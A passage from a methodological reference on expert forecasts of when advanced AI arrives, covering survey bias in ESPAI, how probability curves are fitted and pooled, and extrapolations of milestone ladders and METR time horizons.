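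Until then, a planner should treat both dates as part of the uncertainty. If another survey asks only for probabilities by fixed years, its results should be compared with those of the ESPAI respondents who answered in that form. Comparing them with the combined median will make the other group look more conservative than it is.

### Who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't take part, which could bias the results if their views differed from those of the researchers who did. The organisers compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents using public information. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate, and those from Asia at 84%.

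Under-representing a group distorts the combined date only if its members would have given different answers. Citation count and time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts of HLMI, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If both groups had responded at the same rate, the Asian-educated group would have made up 46% of the 2023 sample instead of 39%. By a rough calculation for this reference, which treats the combined date as a weighted average of the two groups' dates, that change would bring the date forward by less than a year.

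It is harder to check whether strong opinions affect who responds than whether demographics do. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey on its future than people who find the subject silly. In its FAQ, AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that they are few. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% said so about the timing of HLMI. In 2024 the organisers included a link where people could explain why they were declining. Of almost 20,000 people, twelve did so, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research. These responses are too few to show much in either direction.

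Much of the FAQ defends the survey's figures on human extinction, which have attracted the most criticism. Its best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the issue gave the same median risk as everyone else. That argument doesn't automatically apply to the survey's dates. The evidence on dates is the demographic comparison and the small number of enthusiasts, which together make a very large bias unlikely but don't rule out one of a few years.

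The FAQ answers several other objections more briefly. The assessments in the last column are this reference's own.

| Criticism | AI Impacts' reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents skipped many questions | On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The totals look small because each question went to a random subset | Convincing |
| People gave up partway through | 95% of those who answered anything reached the end | Convincing, though another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing |
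| The response rate is too low | An analysis of 199 surveys suggests about 10% for a mailing this large, and a similar survey of AI researchers got 4% | The rate is normal, but a survey with a normal rate can still be biased |
| The organisers wanted to please their funders | Money for this work was easy to find, and much of it went to respondents in order to reduce bias | Plausible; the public questions and anonymised data are a better safeguard |
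| No journal would accept such work | The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 and the 2023 results | Reviewers can check a method but not a forecast for 2047 |

### The missing laboratories

Some relevant people never receive an invitation, which is a separate problem from non-response. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. In 2023 industry researchers were also less likely to reply when invited, which adds to the under-representation.

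Staff at these companies may well expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from several universities. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth. We can't use 25 interviews to calculate how far to adjust a forecast date, and these covered the automation of AI research rather than HLMI as ESPAI defines it. But they do suggest that the missing answers would move the forecast earlier.

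Including more laboratory researchers would change the survey's forecast by only a few years, even on extreme assumptions. If they should make up a tenth of the sample, the 2023 round contained none of them, and all of them were certain HLMI would arrive by the early 2040s, adding them would move the 50% date from 2047 to about 2044. (This calculation was made for this reference and again uses a straight line between the 10% and 50% points.) Their views matter more if they know something that other researchers don't, such as how unreleased models perform. A planner would then need a separate estimate from them, because a few extra answers would barely change the result of a survey of thousands. That estimate would have its own bias, since people who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to work at these laboratories.

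### Does publishing in AI make someone a good forecaster?

Grace and colleagues share 80,000 Hours' doubts on this point and cite research in which specialists forecast their own subjects poorly. Their results are another reason for caution, because individual answers vary so widely that most must be far from the truth. Respondents also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When 671 of them compared themselves with the typical AI researcher, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" about the timing of HLMI.

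Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good one when their errors differ from person to person and cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove the framing effect, which moves a whole group's answers in the same direction, and surveying another ten thousand researchers wouldn't reduce it. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because more people answered, so the survey estimates the average opinion more precisely. The narrower band doesn't mean that researchers had come to agree, or that the average was closer to the truth.

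AI Impacts argues that a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already acting on a guess about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official. AI Impacts also concedes in its FAQ that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. That seems right, and it justifies including ESPAI in a forecast, but not ranking researchers above practised forecasters. A later section compares the 2016 answers with what has happened since.

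### A checklist for any expert survey

The same points apply to any survey that offers a date for advanced AI:

- Find out how the organisers made their list of invitees, and who could never have been on it.
- Look for the number of people who answered the particular question. It may be a small fraction of the advertised total.
- Date the forecast by when people answered, which can be almost two years before publication.
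- Read the full wording, including any conditions and the questions that came just before.
- Check whether the organisers asked for years, for probabilities or for both. If they used one form only, assume that the other could have moved the median by a decade or more.
- See whether anyone compared respondents with non-respondents, and whether the under-represented groups gave different answers.
- Ask for the spread of individual forecasts, and don't accept a confidence interval for the average in its place.
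- Prefer surveys that publish their questions and anonymised answers, so that someone else can redo the analysis.
- When two rounds of a survey differ, check that the invitees, the wording and the data cleaning stayed the same before concluding that opinion has moved.

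## Turning the answers into one probability curve

Most sources publish only a few points on a probability curve, and a planner often needs a year between or beyond them. Getting the whole curve can take two steps. Fitting draws a smooth curve through one set of answers, and pooling combines many people's curves. Metaculus pools its users' forecasts before publishing them, so its figures need only fitting, while the raw answers to ESPAI need both. The calculations below are this reference's own unless the text credits a source.

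### Fitting a curve to two points

According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance that the criteria in the general AI question would be met by 2029 and a 50% chance that they would be met by 2033. Those dates are 3 and 7 years after 2026.

A lognormal distribution is a common choice for waiting times. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait can't be negative and the late side stretches out further than the early side. The curve is

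F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

where t is the wait in years, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median wait and σ controls the width. Turned round, the formula gives the wait at which the curve reaches any probability p:

t(p) = exp(μ + σ·z(p))

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is −0.674 for 25%, 0 for 50%, 0.674 for 75% and 1.282 for 90%.

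The median of the Metaculus forecast gives μ = ln 7, or about 1.95, and the lower quartile then gives σ = ln(7/3) / 0.674, or about 1.26. With these parameters, the curve reaches 75% after 16.3 years, in about 2042, and 90% after 35 years, in about 2061.

The mean wait is 7·exp(σ²/2), or about 15 years, more than twice the median. Almost half of that mean comes from the one-in-ten chance of a date after 2061, a period about which the two points give no information. As with the hotel robot, the mean would not exist if there were any chance of "never", so a planner should use the median and other points on the curve.

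Small differences in how we read the dates also change the curve. If "by 2029" and "by 2033" mean the end of those years, the waits from mid-February 2026 are about 3.9 and 7.9 years, and σ falls to 1.05. The 75% year stays at 2042, but the 90% year moves from 2061 to 2056.

### How much of the tail comes from the shape

Other two-parameter curves can pass through the same two points. A gamma distribution whose shape parameter is a whole number k describes the wait for k random events that occur at a steady average rate. The log-logistic resembles the lognormal but gives extreme dates more probability.

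| Curve through 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033 | Chance by 2036 | 75% year | 90% year | Mean wait | Chance of a date after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 63% | 2040 | 2048 | 10 years | 0.04% |
| Lognormal | 61% | 2042 | 2061 | 15 years | 3% |
| Log-logistic | 61% | 2042 | 2064 | 26 years | 4.5% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for a ministry planning ten years ahead, because 2036 is close to the points that forecasters supplied. Beyond about 2045, the curve depends mostly on the formula. The gamma and lognormal distributions differ by 13 years on the date by which the milestone is 90% likely to have arrived, and by a factor of about 70 on the chance that it arrives after 2100.

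The Metaculus page from February 2025 offers a check on the choice of curve because it showed more than two points. A lognormal fitted to that page's lower quartile and median puts the upper quartile in 2041 and just under 2% of the probability after 2199. A gamma fitted to the same points puts the upper quartile in 2037 and less than one in a million after 2199. The page showed April 2038 and 1.7%, so the gamma was closer on the upper quartile and the lognormal was far closer on the probability after 2199. In the figures from the second half of 2026, the published upper quartile of October 2036 also falls between the two fits.

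Neither shape is right, which is unsurprising because each user can combine up to five bell curves and Metaculus then merges the results. The planner should use the upper quartile where Metaculus publishes one, and use the two-point fit only when nothing else is available. A lognormal is the safer default for that fit because it leaves some probability on very late dates.

### Fitting three answers from one person

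Each ESPAI respondent gave three points, in one framing or the other. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density is

f(t) = t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k)·θ^k)

where k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The probability curve F(t) is the area under this density from zero to t.

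The gamma has two parameters, so it can match any two consistent points exactly, but those two points then determine the third. Adamczewski reports that in the 2023 data, the median answers for HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma that matches the first two reaches 90% after about 53 years, which is very close, while a lognormal reaches it after 80. But if someone answers 5, 20 and 200 years, a gamma that matches the first two answers still reaches 90% after about 53 years. To get closer to 200, it would have to miss at least one of them.

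The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing the least bad curve. Such a rule is called a loss function, and the analyst picks the k and θ that make it smallest. The organisers used squared error. If pᵢ is the respondent's probability at point i and qᵢ is the fitted curve's probability at the same point, the squared error is

L = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Squared error penalizes a gap of five percentage points equally anywhere on the curve, which is much too lenient near the ends. Suppose a respondent gives a 90% chance by some year and the fitted curve gives almost 100%. The curve nearly eliminates the respondent's one-in-ten chance of a later date, but this adds at most 0.01 to the loss. The fitting program can therefore produce such a curve if it matches the other two answers better.

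In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted gamma gave 99.98%, which changed the odds by a factor of 777. The bad fits in his ranking typically matched two answers well and the third poorly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% answer. He estimates informally that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

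He recommends log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ·ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·ln(1 − qᵢ)]

This penalty grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 0 or 1 while the respondent's does not. For example, fitting 99.98% to a respondent's 90% adds about 26 times as much log loss as fitting 59.98% to a respondent's 50%, although the squared errors are equal. Log loss spreads the error more sensibly among the three points, but it doesn't help the gamma match all of them.

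Adamczewski also tried curves that match all three answers exactly, using an interpolation method he had developed. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. He is highly confident that these "flexible" curves represent individual respondents better, but after pooling, the result was almost the same as with the gamma. Changing the loss function or using other textbook distributions also made hardly any difference. His finding that the flexible curves mattered little is more believable because he had an obvious interest in finding the opposite.

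He doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable. The small effect doesn't contradict the differences in the table above, because the Metaculus example extends a curve far beyond its highest known point, 50%, whereas a respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing gives a point at 90%, and every reasonable curve has to stay close to that point.

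Some FAOL answers constrain the curve much less. Among people asked for the probability of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. For half of that group, then, at least 90% of the probability is left for after year 50, and only the fitted curve determines how it is spread. At least 15% of the group answered 0% even for 50 years, and no formula can be used to work out from those answers whether the person expects FAOL in 60 years or in 6,000. The late part of any FAOL curve therefore deserves little trust.

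### Four ways to pool

Once everyone has a curve, the analyst has to combine them. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the probabilities in each year. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's curve and there are n people, the pooled curve is

F(t) = (1/n)·Σ Fᵢ(t)

A second rule is to take the median probability in each year, so half of the individual curves lie above the pooled curve in that year and half lie below it.

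The geometric mean of odds works with odds in place of probabilities. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

O(t) = [Π Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))]^(1/n), and F(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

All three rules combine probabilities at a fixed year. One can also fix a probability and average the years at which each person's forecast reaches it.

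An example with three hypothetical forecasters shows how far the rules diverge. Each forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve. The first curve is centred on 2035 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 years, the second on 2045 with 10 years, and the third on 2070 with 20 years.

| Pooling rule | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 23% | 83% |
| Median of probabilities | 16% | 99.4% |
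| Geometric mean of odds | 17% | 99.998% |
| Average of dates | 10% | 96% |

The third forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the milestone will not have been reached by 2070. Only the mean of probabilities keeps much of that doubt. The geometric mean of odds loses nearly all of it because the first forecaster's bell curve implies odds of almost 800 billion to one that the milestone will be reached by then. Nobody who picks a centre and a width for a curve intends to state such odds, but the geometric mean still gives them full weight.

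Each rule has its own weakness:

- The mean of probabilities barely registers the difference between a small probability and a tiny one. In Adamczewski's example, pooling 1% with 10% gives 5.5%, and pooling 0.1% with 10% gives 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. If the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for it, the mean wastes that information.
- The median ignores how far away the minority is, and it can jump when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose 51 people give a 2% chance and 50 give 98%. The median is 2%, and it becomes 98% if one person changes sides. Adamczewski found clusters near 0 and near 1 in the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, so the problem is a real one.
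- The geometric mean of odds breaks down when anyone gives exactly 0% or 100%. A single zero makes the pooled probability zero, a single 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur the result is undefined. In ESPAI, this happens for nearly every year.
- The average of dates collapses under very long waits. With "never" counted as 100 million years, the mean raw answer for a 90% chance of HLMI came to about 457,000 years, against a median of 50.

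That treatment of "never" does no harm under the organisers' own rule, because someone with a wait of 100 million years adds practically nothing to the mean probability for 2050, and a wait of ten million years would add just as little. Grace and colleagues confirm that their results were insensitive to the number chosen.

Analysts can partly solve the problem with zeros by replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones before taking the geometric mean, but the result then depends on where they set the limits. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean of the ESPAI probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits at 10% and 90%. He considers those limits severe, since the survey asked people for dates at 10% and 90%.

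With fewer forecasts and no exact zeros, the geometric mean is usable. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each individual forecast in a group forecast of AGI dates, then pooled the curves using the geometric mean. He got a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2104. He described these figures, now only of historical interest, as fairly similar to those from the original method of combining the same forecasts.

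Unlike the other rules, the median gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across years. Adamczewski believed this was a theorem but hadn't proved it. It holds for an odd number of continuous, rising curves. For example, the median probability in 2050 is at least 30% exactly when most of the curves have reached 30% by 2050, and the same condition determines whether the median date for 30% is 2050 or earlier. With an even number of curves, averaging the middle two can produce small differences between the two curves.

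Medians also cause trouble when people divide 100% among several outcomes, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three people split their probability across three scenarios as 60/30/10%, 10/60/30% and 30/10/60%, the median for each scenario is 30%, and the total is only 90%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses averages for such questions. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that LEAP's panelists would describe progress up to 2030 as "rapid" and a 28% chance that they would call it "slow", which leaves 49% for the middle scenario.

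### What the rules do to the 2023 survey

The pooling method changes the estimate even before anyone fits a curve. Among ESPAI respondents given the fixed-years framing, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18%, and the median was 10%. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median was again 10%. A planner looking at the early 2030s would therefore get an estimate for HLMI almost twice as high by using the mean of these answers instead of the median.

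Adamczewski's reanalysis changed several things at once. It combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, replaced the gamma distribution with his flexible curves, and pooled by the median.

| Curve from the 2023 survey | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma fits, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma fits, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
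| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible fits, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for the 50% year of FAOL. The six-year difference from Adamczewski's figure is small beside the other uncertainties in that curve.)

The combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the curves above it. Averaging all the probabilities could not have produced this, because the mean of two curves always lies between them. The shape of the fits makes very little difference, so the change of pooling rule must be responsible. In every case that Adamczewski compared, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it, so its probability was concentrated in a shorter period. His combined curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the original HLMI curve, even though the combined curve includes the much more scattered FAOL answers.

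He rates the numerical impact of using the median as high, but his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". He says he chose it only because it gives the same answer in both directions, and he calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. So the dates 2048, 2073 and 2103 show how sensitive the survey's results are to the method of analysis, and shouldn't be treated as corrections to the published dates.

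He also combines HLMI with FAOL, a separate decision in which he has moderate confidence. He argues that the two questions describe nearly the same event and that separate results let readers pick the one they prefer. Among 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave HLMI alone. This is a fair argument about how results get reported. But if respondents read the FAOL question as being about adoption, as some probably did, the combined curve mixes two events and is not a forecast of either. For planning, it is better to keep the curves separate and test the plan against each.

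A reader without the raw data can approximate the published HLMI curve well by fitting a lognormal to its 10% point (2027) and 50% point (2047), with time measured from 2023. This lognormal reaches 20% in 2030 and 80% in 2101, while the published curve reaches those levels in 2031 and 2110. A single gamma through the same two points reaches 80% in about 2077, more than thirty years too early. The organisers did use gammas throughout, but they averaged many with very different centres, and the average has a much longer tail than a typical one of those gammas.

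### Uncertainty and disagreement

That longer tail comes from disagreement. The law of total variance shows exactly how much disagreement adds. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If forecaster i has a mean date mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ, and m̄ is the average of the mean dates, the variance of the averaged curve is

V = (1/n)·Σ sᵢ² + (1/n)·Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The first term is the average uncertainty that individuals admit to, and the second is the disagreement between them.

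For the three hypothetical forecasters, the first term is (25 + 100 + 400) / 3 = 175. Their mean dates average 2050, so the second term is (225 + 25 + 400) / 3, or about 217. The total is about 392, and its square root gives a pooled standard deviation of about 20 years. Disagreement between the forecasters accounts for 55% of the variance. Averaging their dates instead would give a standard deviation of only 11.7 years, the average of 5, 10 and 20, which is the same result as if all three had a mean date of 2050.

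The mean of probabilities keeps the forecasters' disagreement in the curve, which makes sense for a planner who can't tell which of the three is right. It is the forecast of someone who picks one of them at random and believes that person completely. This rule is cautious, and it can be too cautious when each forecaster has different good evidence. Someone who knew all the evidence should be more certain than any of the three, but the averaged curve is wider than two of the three individual curves.

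Some of the disagreement in surveys is noise unrelated to AI. On Adamczewski's combined curve, the middle half of the individual probabilities for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%, and he points out that part of this range comes from differences in wording. One could argue that expert opinion is therefore unstable rather than divided, but the spread belongs in a planner's uncertainty either way.

LEAP measures both components directly. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their own forecasts and built pooled distributions from them. Over all the questions on which people could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from within individual forecasters and 51% from differences between them. The split varies by subject:

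| LEAP question | Within forecasters | Between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: share of US ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Public: the same question | 34% | 66% |
| Experts: share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Experts: the same question for 2040 | 48% | 52% |

On the 2040 drug question, the median expert's lower and upper quartiles were 10% and 43%, while those of the pooled distribution were 8.4% and 53.8%. Treating a typical expert's range as the full uncertainty would have put the upper quartile about eleven percentage points too low.

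These questions are about levels in a given year, so the even split needn't hold for AGI dates. The variance formula can't show whether it does in ESPAI, because a single "never" would outweigh all the other answers. It is more practical there to compare the quartiles of the pooled curve with those of typical individual curves.

In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and Kuusela (2026) break down experts' disagreement about the economic effects of AI. Most of it seems to come from different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about when they will arrive. A labour ministry that carried only the spread in arrival dates into its jobs forecast would therefore leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

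## From dates of milestones to a path of progress

A probability curve for one milestone gives the chance that it will have arrived by 2031, but not what AI systems will be able to do in 2031 if it hasn't. To estimate that, a planner needs a path of progress. The planner can build one by putting several milestones in order of date, by using forecasts of the level of progress at a given date, or by fitting a growth model to both kinds of forecast. The calculations below are our own unless the text credits a source.

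### A ladder of milestones

Most of the milestones in the ladder below come from ESPAI. Besides HLMI and FAOL, the survey covers 39 narrow tasks. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. In October 2023, respondents gave all but six of these tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The ladder includes the two Metaculus questions and five of those six tasks, with dates for the tasks from Grace and colleagues.

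| Milestone | Even odds by | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI question | September 2027 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| General AI question | November 2030 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
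| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2042 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| HLMI | 2047 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| FAOL | 2116 | ESPAI, October 2023 |

The table's dates come from two groups of people, and the Metaculus forecasters answered about three years after the survey respondents. The order of milestones from different sources therefore reflects the forecasters as much as the difficulty of the tasks. For example, the table implies that a system will pass the general AI tests about five years before any system can replicate a machine-learning paper, although nobody forecast that gap. It is safer to take the order and spacing from one source and use the other as a check.

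Mixing rounds of the same survey causes the same problem. Respondents in December 2024 put HLMI at 2042. If a planner combined that date with the milestone dates from the 2023 round, the resulting path would have machines that can do every task arriving three years before machines that can prove publishable theorems.

Even within one survey round, some milestones are in an impossible order. For example, the 2023 respondents dated the automation of surgeons and AI researchers after HLMI. The 2050 date for solving the mathematical problems is less clearly wrong. Nobody has solved them yet, so a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at them for some years.

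The order can also change between surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match retail workers by 2031 and to write a bestselling book by 2049. In the 2023 results, the bestseller comes first. A planner should therefore enforce only the orderings that follow from the milestones' definitions.

Small differences in wording matter too. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. ESPAI's version of the question requires the AI to work without human input, which probably explains some of the ten-year difference.

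Before using any ordered list of milestones, the planner should remove those that AI systems have already reached. Each remaining milestone needs a range of dates as well as a median. For the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, Levermore (2023) tabulates the median answers for the dates by which each task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved.

### Joining a date to a gap

Some questions are about the time between two milestones instead of a date. Adding the median gap to the median date of the earlier milestone usually does not give the median date of the later one.

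Suppose a first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2 or 6 years, and a second is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 9 years later. If the date and the gap are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 15 years. Their median is 7 years, although the medians of the two waits add up to only 4. The median total is higher because a long wait for either milestone makes the total long, even if the other wait is short.

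Adding the two medians gives the right answer if an early first milestone always comes with a short gap and a late one with a long gap. The possible totals are then 2, 4 and 15 years, with a median of 4. The median total therefore depends on how the date and the gap are related, which can't be worked out from the two medians alone.

This explains much of the earlier oddity in the Metaculus figures, where adding the median gap to the weak AGI median gave a date ten months before the general AI median. The same pattern had already appeared in a November 17, 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. It showed a weak AGI median of October 2027, a gap of 42.2 months and a general AI median of July 2032. Adding the gap to the weak AGI median puts superintelligence about 15 months before general AI.

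We repeated the sum for the later figures using full probability distributions. We measured time from October 26, 2026, removed the quarter of the weak AGI probability that fell before then, and fitted lognormal distributions to the rest and to the gap. If the weak AGI date and the gap are independent, the median date for superintelligence is around the end of 2032. If they move together perfectly, it is around October 2030. The general AI median of November 2030 is close to the earlier date and about two years before the later one, so forecasters may not have expected superintelligence to come before general AI.

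ESPAI has its own gap questions. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years of HLMI and within thirty. The median answers from 282 people were 10% and 60%. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median gap of about 19 years. For a similar question about a dramatic speed-up in technology, for example by a factor of ten, the median answers were 20% and 80%, which give a median gap of about eight years.

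Metaculus users thus expect superintelligence a little over two years after weak AGI, while researchers expected a wait of 19 years from a far more advanced starting point. The definitions of the final milestone differ, but hardly enough to explain this disagreement. Planners should model the two gaps as separate scenarios, because their average would represent neither group.

### Drawing the dates together

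The practical solution is to simulate many possible futures and keep the dates in each one consistent. Drawing each date separately from its own distribution can put the milestones in the wrong order. With lognormal distributions fitted to the Metaculus figures, general AI arrives before weak AGI in about one simulated future in three.

Throwing away the impossible draws restores the order but changes the forecast, because it favours early dates for the first milestone and late dates for the second. A better procedure is this:

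1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 to represent how fast AI progresses in this future.
2. Read each milestone's date off its own probability curve at that height. A draw of 0.25, for example, gives the lower quartile of every curve.
3. Where a source gives a gap, draw the gap and add it to the date of the lower rung, so that the upper rung can never come first.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and store each set of dates as one path.

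Using the same number for every milestone leaves each published curve unchanged and keeps the dates in order as long as the curves don't cross. But it assumes that if AGI comes early, every other milestone does too, including house wiring. Adding some independent variation to each milestone relaxes that assumption, and the planner can compare the results with and without it.

The surveys help little in choosing how much variation to add. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. If they chose the four tasks at random, only about 20 people saw any particular pair, which is too few to estimate whether people who expect one task early also expect the other early.

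### Asking for a level

A level question asks what value a measure will reach by a given date, so it doesn't need a ladder of milestones. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collected forecasts of several measures for the end of that year. In the previous year's exercise, the project took each person's median and published the median of those. This gives a usable central value but leaves out how unsure each person was. The forecasters in that exercise also had short timelines, with a median date of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task.

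LEAP also includes questions about levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round on subjects such as company valuations, hiring and the building of very large data centres. But LEAP's most useful questions for estimating a path of capability are about METR's time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the same task. The LEAP questions use the 80% horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found to be about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert a full working week.

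The table repeats the doubling times calculated earlier for experts and superforecasters, and adds the public's answers and an average pace. The calculations again start from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and take each year to mean the end of that year.

| Median answer of | Horizon at end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Doubling time to end of 2026 | Doubling time after 2026 | Average over the whole period |
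|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months | 23 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months | 58 months |

All three groups expected rapid growth for the rest of 2026 and much slower growth afterwards. If "2030" means the start of the year, the experts' doubling time after 2026 falls from 39 months to 29, but their forecast still implies a sharp slowdown.

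### A real slowdown, or two answers that don't fit together?

The wording of the questions may explain some of the change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the first question asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The second asked when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take an expert "8 hours or more". Taken literally, that includes tasks of 20 or 100 hours, on which models succeed less often, so a model would need a horizon well above eight hours to qualify. If panelists had a 16-hour horizon in mind, the experts' later doubling time would be 21 months. Keeping the seven-month pace until the end of 2030 would require them to have meant about 370 hours, or nine working weeks, which is an implausible reading of the question.

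Many experts may really have expected a slowdown. Their median year for AGI was 2050, and with a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would exceed a working lifetime well before then. But the superforecasters gave almost the same AGI date, 2047, even though their answers on time horizons imply a slowdown only about half as severe. This suggests that panelists did not derive their eight-hour dates from a settled view of long-run progress.

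We think both explanations are partly true, and that inconsistency accounts for a substantial share. Individual answers would settle the matter. If the people who gave high figures for 2026 also gave early dates for reaching eight hours, each person probably had a coherent path in mind that the medians don't show.

The measured trend fits the short-term answers much better than the long-term ones. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is about the pace that experts and superforecasters expected for the rest of 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that growth in 2023–2025 matched the longer trend to within 11%, with no sign of a slowdown.

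Growth seemed to have sped up. The METR researcher wrote that forecasts made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". On the old trend, the best 50% horizon would have been somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, or less than four hours at 80% success. METR's May measurement was already close to that, with more than seven months of the year left.

That measurement makes the experts' dates look late. The horizon was already 3.1 hours on May 8, so it would have had to stay almost flat for the rest of the year to be at 3.4 hours in December. From 3.1 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives eight hours in February 2027, and a twelve-month doubling time gives September 2027. Even the experts' average doubling time of 23 months gives around the end of 2028. One new model can put the record temporarily ahead of the trend, so a planner shouldn't treat a single jump as a new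 growth rate. But a jump is a good reason to restart the path from the latest measurement.

### Fitting a growth model

The simplest growth model assumes steady doubling:

H(t) = H₀·2^((t − t₀)/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀ and d is the doubling time. Two measurements or forecasts are enough to fit it. The model then gives a level for every year, as well as the date when the horizon reaches any chosen length.

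No single doubling time fits both of the experts' answers, so the model needs a third parameter to describe the slowdown, and the forecast depends heavily on which one is chosen. If each doubling takes longer than the last by a fixed factor, that factor has to be about four to match both answers. The first doubling would take roughly six months, the second two years and the third eight, and the horizon would reach 16 hours in about 2045. If the doubling time instead rises once, at the end of 2026, to a steady 39 months, the horizon would reach 16 hours in early 2034 and nearly 600 hours, or 14 working weeks, by the end of 2050. Both curves fit the experts' answers exactly, but only the second is easy to reconcile with their AGI date.

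Growth could also speed up. METR (2026) considers it a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, so that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. In a simple version, each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1. The horizon then becomes infinite after a finite time:

d + d·r + d·r² + … = d / (1 − r)

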